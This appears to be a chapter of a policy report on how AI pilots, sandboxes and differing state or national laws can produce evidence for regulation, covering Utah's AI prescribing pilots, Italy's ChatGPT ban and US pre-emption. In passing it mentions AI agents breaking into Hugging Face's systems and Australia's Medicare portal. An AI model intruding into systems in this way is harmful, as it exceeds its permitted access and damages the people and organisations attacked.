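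Wang and Yang found that more than 80 percent of the experiments took place in localities richer than the country as a whole. If officials had picked the sites at random, the share should have been roughly half. Much of the bias arose because officials at different levels of government had more to gain from a success than from an accurate answer.

Local politicians also tried harder during an experiment, putting in extra resources that the government could not later match everywhere. The central government did not fully correct for either problem when it interpreted the results.

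The two errors compound. Suppose a policy is worth 6 in rich districts and 2 in poor ones, and half of all districts are rich, so the national average is 4. If eight of ten test sites are rich, the experiment's average is 5.2. If extra effort then raises the results by a quarter, the average becomes 6.5, more than 60 percent too high. Adding more sites chosen the same way would not reduce the overestimate.

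AI sandboxes can lead to the same errors. Firms apply only if they expect to do well, and they can choose an easy product and an easy group of customers. When the pilot ends, a company can make exact copies of its software, which is an advantage over pilots that depend on local politicians. The supervision by doctors is harder to reproduce, and the company may employ fewer of them once the state stops monitoring it.

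### Nolla's acne pilot

On October 5, 2026, Nolla began offering acne prescriptions to adults in Utah. A patient answers questions and scans their face with a phone, and the AI chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages, based on the company's announcement. The last column applies the 3/n rule from the discussion of quiet records.

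| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Upper bound on serious errors if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% |
| Two | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | About 0.6% |
| Three | Everyone after that | A physician checks a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation to a human | Depends on the number of patients |

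According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients. That would bring the total to about 600 and lower the bound to 0.5 percent.

To move up a stage, the AI must agree with physicians in 95 percent of cases, no patient may suffer a serious adverse event, and the state must approve in writing. The agreement test is reasonably strict. An AI that agreed with physicians only 90 percent of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of reaching agreement in 95 out of 100 cases. If it agreed 93 percent of the time, its chance would be about 29 percent.

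The test for serious adverse events is much weaker. If the AI's prescriptions seriously harmed one patient in 200, it would have a 61 percent chance of getting through 100 patients without an incident. The true chance is higher, because two physicians can stop a bad prescription in the first stage. Acne creams seldom cause serious harm, so a more likely danger is that the AI mistakes another condition for acne. If that condition is an early skin cancer, the mistake might go unnoticed until after the pilot ends.

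In the third stage, reviewers will find it hard to notice a rare fault that patients do not report. Suppose Nolla then treats 1,000 people a month and makes one serious error in every 1,000 prescriptions. Each error would have a 10 percent chance of appearing in the monthly sample. The first two stages take at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months of the pilot. Over those nine months, the reviewers would have a 61 percent chance of seeing at least one of these errors.

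Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. If those cases were realistic and the system made no serious errors on them, the upper bound on its serious error rate would be about 0.03 percent, far lower than any the pilot can establish. But the company's tests are not a substitute for the pilot, which was supposed to supply evidence independent of the company.

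### How many patients a comparison needs

An AI's error rate of 1 percent means little unless we know how often human doctors make the same mistakes. If doctors make them 3 percent of the time, the AI is an improvement.

Suppose that dermatologists make an error in 1 percent of acne prescriptions and the AI in 1.5 percent. Researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and accept a 5 percent chance of finding one where none exists. The number of patients they need in each group is about

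7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen levels of certainty. With rates of 0.01 and 0.015, the answer is about 7,750 patients in each group, or 15,500 altogether.

The first two stages of Nolla's pilot are far too small to detect a rise in the error rate from 1 to 1.5 percent. Among 500 patients, dermatologists would make 5 errors on average and the AI 7.5, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. A study with about 280 patients in each group could detect a rise from 1 to 5 percent. The pilot could therefore show that the AI is much worse than a dermatologist if it had a comparison group of patients seen by dermatologists.

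Utah's other prescribing pilots could be larger. The founders of Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 drugs, told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use it in the first year. That would be enough for a comparison if somebody also followed patients who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

Large AI services would have no trouble finding enough people for a pilot. If a legislature wanted to know whether chatbots should have to remind teenagers to take breaks, a company could show the reminder to a randomly chosen half of its teenage users. Detecting a rise in a harm from 1 to 1.1 percent takes about 163,000 people in each group, a small number for a popular chatbot. Companies already test new features this way, so a pilot rule could be cheap. The regulator would still need to choose the measure of harm and see all the data.

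### What a pilot needs to inform a later rule

Random assignment gives the best comparison group. Nolla could choose some applicants by lottery, offer them a video appointment with a dermatologist instead of the AI, and ask both groups about their skin three months later. Utah makes a partial comparison in Doctronic's pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with one another. This is encouraging about the AI's judgment, but doctors can agree on a treatment that does not work, so measuring agreement does not replace tracking patients' health.

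The regulator should choose which outcomes to measure and set the standard for success before any results arrive. Utah writes both into its contracts, though the standards differ by pilot. In one pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98 percent agreement in the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent in the next 1,000. The standard for Nolla is 95 percent.

The state also changed a standard during the pilot. Doctronic's AI could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on its list. The office later required 250 for each group of medicines and took two drugs off the list. The new standard is better, since 250 cases without a serious error put the upper bound on that group's serious error rate at 1.2 percent. But an office that can tighten a standard during a pilot can also loosen it, and passing is weaker evidence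 if officials set the standard after seeing the results.

Regulators also need to publish the results of failed pilots. Utah had about 40 new proposals when it prepared the slides. If it tried 40 products that were no better than ordinary care, and each had a 5 percent chance of looking better by luck, an average of two would look like successes. A lawmaker who heard only about those two would draw the wrong conclusion.

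TechBuzz News (2026) reported at Doctronic's launch that the state would share the pilot's findings publicly. The slides for the medical board describe the early disagreements between doctors and the AI as generally mild but give no figures. The office publishes every contract, so anyone can see what a company has to report each month. People may have to file a state public records request to read the reports themselves.

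Finally, a pilot needs an end date because patients and investors come to depend on it, as Wallsten argued about the US radio spectrum scheme. Utah's 36-month limit protects against this, since the old rule returns unless somebody acts. The limit works less well if the state keeps adding pilots before the early ones have reported. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that in October 2026 the state approved three more pilots that could lead to care without human review.

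Someone must also be able to stop a pilot early. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. Officials refused a day later, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a fair answer for the first phase, when stopping would have prevented little harm and lost some evidence. It won't apply in the later phases, when the AI issues renewals before a physician sees them. The board can only advise, so the office that set up the pilot also decides whether to end it.

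### Harms that escape the pilot

A pilot limits harm only if the harm stays among the people taking part. In the two-period example, a pilot rule on half the market had a total cost of 3.05, compared with 3.3 for waiting. If harm from the unregulated half reached everybody, so that the pilot prevented none of it, the total would rise to 4.3, which is worse than either waiting or a permanent rule.

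No government could run a pilot in which a few firms release open-weight models that help people make biological weapons. The victims could be outside the state running the pilot, and the state could not recall the models when the 12 months were up. The same is true of AI agents that can break into other companies' computers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Utah's office is sensibly less willing to test a product the worse the harm from a wrong answer and the harder it is to undo.

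Milder harms can also spread beyond a sandbox. Nolla's AI is allowed to prescribe clindamycin, an antibiotic. If it prescribed the drug too freely, resistant bacteria could spread to people who had never used the app, and a study of Nolla's patients would miss most of that harm. The effect would be negligible with 500 patients, but it might not be if every state copied the scheme.

A small pilot also misses effects that appear only when nearly everyone takes part. For example, a pilot with a few hundred patients cannot show whether medical students would stop choosing dermatology.

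Governments can still pilot some of the rules meant to prevent severe harms, even where they cannot stage the harms themselves. A regulator could ask a few developers to report invented incidents, without warning the officials who receive the reports, and measure how long each report takes to reach someone who can act on it. A drill like this in Australia could have revealed that OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal would go to an address that staff checked once a day.

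## Different laws in different places as experiments

Utah sets up its pilots deliberately, but lawmakers also create comparisons by accident whenever one state or country regulates AI and its neighbour does not. These natural experiments, like Facebook's staggered rollout to US colleges, are useful only if researchers can separate the effect they want to measure from other differences between the places.

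### Comparing two changes

Suppose state A starts requiring chatbots to warn users who are about to send money to a stranger, and state B does not. The table gives invented figures for fraud complaints per 100,000 people.

| | Year before the law | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (new law) | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| State B (no law) | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| A minus B | 10 | 2 | −8 |

The difference-in-differences method compares the change in state A with the change in state B. Complaints rose by 6 in B, so without the law they would presumably have risen from 50 to 56 in A. A had only 48, so the estimated effect of the law is 8 fewer complaints. Someone who looked only at A would credit the law with preventing 2. Someone who compared the two states only after the law began might think it had failed, because A had more fraud than B.

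This estimate is right only if complaints in the two states would have followed the same trend without the law. If A's complaints had been steady for years while B's had been rising by 6 a year, the law would account for only 2. Researchers therefore check whether the trends were similar in earlier years, although they could still have diverged later.

The law must also have no effect on complaints in state B. If companies add the warning in both states, B has 38 complaints instead of 46. Complaints then fall by 2 in each state and the estimated effect is zero, even though the law prevented 8 complaints in each. If fraudsters respond by moving from A to B, the estimate overstates the law's benefit.

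A third difficulty is the small number of places. Even if a law does nothing, the one state that adopts it has a 25 percent chance of showing the largest fall among four similar states. It takes 20 states to bring that chance down to 5 percent. Data on millions of residents don't solve this problem, because a scandal or a police campaign in one state affects all its residents at once.

Finally, both states must measure the same thing. If A's law also sets up a hotline, complaints may rise because reporting is easier. Many AI laws have this problem because they require incidents to be reported, which increases the number of recorded incidents.

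### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. People in neighbouring countries kept access throughout.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They recorded whether each programmer produced anything on each day, and compared the last Monday to Thursday before the ban with the first Monday to Thursday after it began.

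Users were active on about 23 percent of days, and the ban made no clear difference to this figure overall. Among less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the share of active days rose by about 2 percentage points. Other programmers accepted more of the code these users proposed. Experienced users closed somewhat fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners answers they could not tell were wrong, but accept that it may just have distracted them.

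Activity in Italy and the other countries had followed similar trends before the ban. When Kreitmeir and Raschky pretended that the ban had begun a week earlier, or before Easter in 2022, they found no comparable effects. These checks make a coincidence less likely. But the study covers only one country with a ban and three without, and they calculated its margins of error as if nothing else could have affected all Italian users that week.

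Many Italians also tried to get around the ban. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index. Use of the hard-to-block entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9 percent higher over the week. If half of ChatGPT's users evade a ban, researchers will measure only about half the effect of losing access.

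### Conflicting results from the same ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky had reported a quite different result in their first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Among about 8,000 users, they found that the chance of releasing finished software halved for two working days, but only for users who listed an employer or other organisation. Three other measures of those users' output showed no clear change.

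Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over 16 weeks and found that it reduced output, most of all for beginners.

| Study | Countries without a ban | Period | All users studied | Newer users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | 2 working days before, 2 after | Releases down by half (users with an organisation) | No clear change |
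| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before, 4 after | No clear change | Active days up about 8% |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

The length of the study period cannot fully explain why the two studies' findings differ. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to show the effects on software projects, but in their own weekly results, output fell by about 8 percent in the first week, which includes the four days Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The teams also chose different users, comparison countries and definitions of a beginner, and nobody has established which of these choices matters most.

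The two teams even disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues give later dates for the European release of both. Bonabi and colleagues also tried to rule out VPNs as a problem by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had one. That check is weak because searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day.

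Financial analysts provide a cleaner comparison, because analysts in Italy and abroad often cover the same company. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts. Forecasts also became less accurate.

All these studies measure the ban's downsides, and none measures whether it protected anyone's privacy, which was its purpose. GitHub records every change to a program, but nobody keeps a similar record of privacy harms. Research on the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, has a similar gap. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and co-authors, found that European firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable US firms two years after the law took effect, but this doesn't show how much harm the law prevented. A legislature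 that relies on such studies will usually learn about a rule's downsides before its benefits, which makes delay look better than it is.

### The school bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

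New York's ban allows a comparison within one city, between students in the last year of middle school and those in the first year of high school. Most local events would affect both groups. But the two groups take different state tests, so researchers would have to give them a common one. Los Angeles exempts no grade, so researchers would have to compare its students with those in other California districts, who take the same state tests.

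Neither district can easily control what students do at home. If most students who used AI keep using it there, average scores will hardly change. As with Australia's age limit, a finding of no effect would then be better evidence about enforcement than about the technology.

Los Angeles could still get good evidence by ending the moratorium in stages. It has hundreds of schools, so it could allow AI in a randomly chosen half of them a year before the rest, and give all students the same supervised test without AI.

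### Why laws on the most capable models are hard to compare

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to a few very large developers, which offer the same models almost everywhere. If a developer tests a model more carefully because of California's law, people in Nevada get the more carefully tested model too. As in the example where both states get the fraud warning, comparing the two states would show no effect, however much good the law did.

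The harms also cross borders. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal belonged to a Californian company, but a researcher who compared incidents by country would count this incident as evidence against Australia's laws.

Some laws change before they produce any evidence. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, but in May 2026, before its main duties took effect, the governor signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. Companies that had prepared for the original act would complicate any comparison, because they changed their behaviour before a law was in force.

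Catastrophes are far too rare for researchers to measure a law's effect on them by comparing countries. Suppose that 25 countries have a law and 25 do not, that a country without one has a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and that the law halves this chance. Researchers would need about 70 catastrophes for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and that many would take about 180 years to occur. Even this estimate assumes that each catastrophe stays within one country.

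However, researchers can compare what regulators find out. California and New York will receive reports from many of the same developers, but on different deadlines. If both states receive a report on the same incident, officials could check whether the shorter deadline produced useful early facts or only hurried guesses.

Laws on local uses of AI are better experiments. When a state regulates AI in hiring or medical prescribing, most of the people affected live there, and a company can often change the product for one state.

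### Why states may experiment badly

Louis Brandeis, a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1932 that a state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) explains why the rest of the country may learn too little from such experiments.

In the model, two states each choose a policy on a scale, which for AI might run from simple disclosure to strict licensing. Each state has a favourite point on the scale and likes a policy less the further it is from that point. After choosing a policy, each state decides whether to pay for a serious trial of it, and a successful trial raises the policy's value by 1. After seeing both results, each state keeps its own policy or copies the other's.

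The working paper, Callander and Harstad (2013), gives an example in which a trial costs 0.25 and succeeds one time in three, and a success is worth 1 to each of two states. A state on its own would run the trial, because the expected gain of 0.33 exceeds the cost. But if the other state is already testing the same policy, a second trial helps only when it succeeds and the first one fails. The chance of that is 1/3 × 2/3, so the state running the second trial would expect to gain 0.22, which is less than the cost. As in Gans's example of two countries, each state would rather the other ran the trial, even though a second trial would be worth 0.44 to the two together, more than it costs.

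A state can discourage this by testing a policy its neighbour wouldn't copy, so that the neighbour has to run its own trial. Both states then choose policies that are too far apart, and neither learns much it can use. The table shows the results when the two states' favourite points are 0.3 apart.

| Who decides | Distance between the two policies | Average gain per state |
|---|---|---|
| The states, acting for their joint benefit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
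| Each state for itself | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Each state at first, then a central government that imposes one of the two policies on both | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Under a central government, a state that runs no trial, or a failed one, may have to adopt its neighbour's policy. Each state therefore has more reason to run its own trial and less need to choose an unattractive policy. The drawback is that one state must abandon its policy even when both trials succeed. In this example, central control is better only if the favourite points are less than about 0.35 apart.

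Central control also becomes less attractive as the number of states grows. With 50 states, it can be better only if each trial has less than a 2 percent chance of success. Payments work better in the model. The states reach the best joint outcome without central control if a state that copies a successful policy pays the right amount to the state that tested it. A federal prize for a state whose law others adopt might have a similar effect.

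The prediction that states will let others go first seems more relevant to AI than the prediction that they will choose unattractive policies. New York, for example, adopted the same threshold as California for its strictest duties.

### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Congress can pass a statute that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption. It has not done so for AI, although Republicans were trying again in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes most of the later moves.

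| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | President Trump orders the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and bars states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funds |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 4 | Representatives Trahan and Obernolte publish their draft bill with a three-year override |
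| July 1 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's |
| November 19 | Trahan proposes "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one |

EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can invalidate a state law, so such laws remain in force unless a court or Congress acts. But lawsuits may have an effect even without a ruling. Colorado replaced its act while suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending.

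The June draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while stopping states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan and Obernolte's current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate the companies and people who use AI.

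Supporters of a national standard have a good argument that complying with many different state laws is expensive. If complying with each state's version of a rule takes $200,000 of legal work, complying with 20 versions costs $4 million. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford this, but a start-up may not be able to. Developers may also follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, which lets one state's voters decide for the whole country.

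Uniform national rules would also destroy less evidence than their opponents might think, at least in the three areas the FRONTIER Act covers. Developers behave much the same in every state, so comparing states would reveal little about whether those rules prevent harm. The greater loss would be the information regulators collect under state laws. If Congress replaced California's reporting duty with a weaker one, regulators would know less about every developer. A single national rule would also make it harder to find out whether another design works better.

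A federal floor avoids much of this loss. States could try stricter rules, and researchers could compare them with the federal minimum, though they could no longer compare them with having no rule. But somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, one state might require reports within three days but only after a death, while another allows 15 days but also covers near misses.

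The FRONTIER Act's limits on state regulation are roughly right for learning, because they leave states free to regulate the uses of AI where comparisons between states work best. That freedom depends on how courts read the word "developer". OpenAI both develops models and runs ChatGPT, so a broad reading could stop a state from testing some rules on chatbots.

Callander and Harstad's model gives little support to pre-empting state laws before they have produced results, because its central government chooses a policy only after seeing how the trials turned out. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Democrats take control of the House that same month and will have more than one bipartisan plan to consider, including the outline that the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release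 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. If Congress wants a national standard soon, it could keep the existing state reporting duties for a few years and then choose between them based on the evidence.

### Binding international rules

If a treaty applied the same rule to every country, researchers could only compare the years before and after it. AI changes so quickly that they would struggle to separate the treaty's effect from the effect of newer models.

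However, trying different rules in different countries first can give misleading evidence about whether a rule would work if every country adopted it. Suppose that ten countries have the computing power to train a dangerous model, and nine of them forbid it. A developer can move to the tenth, and since the harm would cross borders, people in all ten countries face the same risk as before. Comparing the nine with the tenth would show no benefit from the ban, even though it might remove most of the risk if the tenth country joined. A government that waited for evidence from partial bans would never get it, or would wrongly conclude that bans do not work.

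A regulator can learn from mandatory incident reports even if no other country requires them. Governments can therefore test reporting forms, audits and whistleblower protections at home before writing them into a treaty. Limits that work only if every country adopts them cannot be tested this way, so governments have to rely on other evidence, such as trials of the methods inspectors would use to detect secret training.

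Once a rule applies everywhere, measurements over time can partly replace comparisons between places. The Montreal Protocol banned CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, in every country. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and co-authors reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012, and other scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Scientists could detect and trace the rise because instruments around the world had been measuring the gas for decades. A treaty on AI would need its own measurements, such as records of large computing clusters. To have a baseline, governments would have to start collecting them before the treaty took effect.

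Negotiators could also deliberately leave some differences in place. A treaty might require every country to use the same form for incident reports but let each choose a deadline of one, three or 15 days. After a few years, the members could compare the reports and adopt the deadline that worked best.
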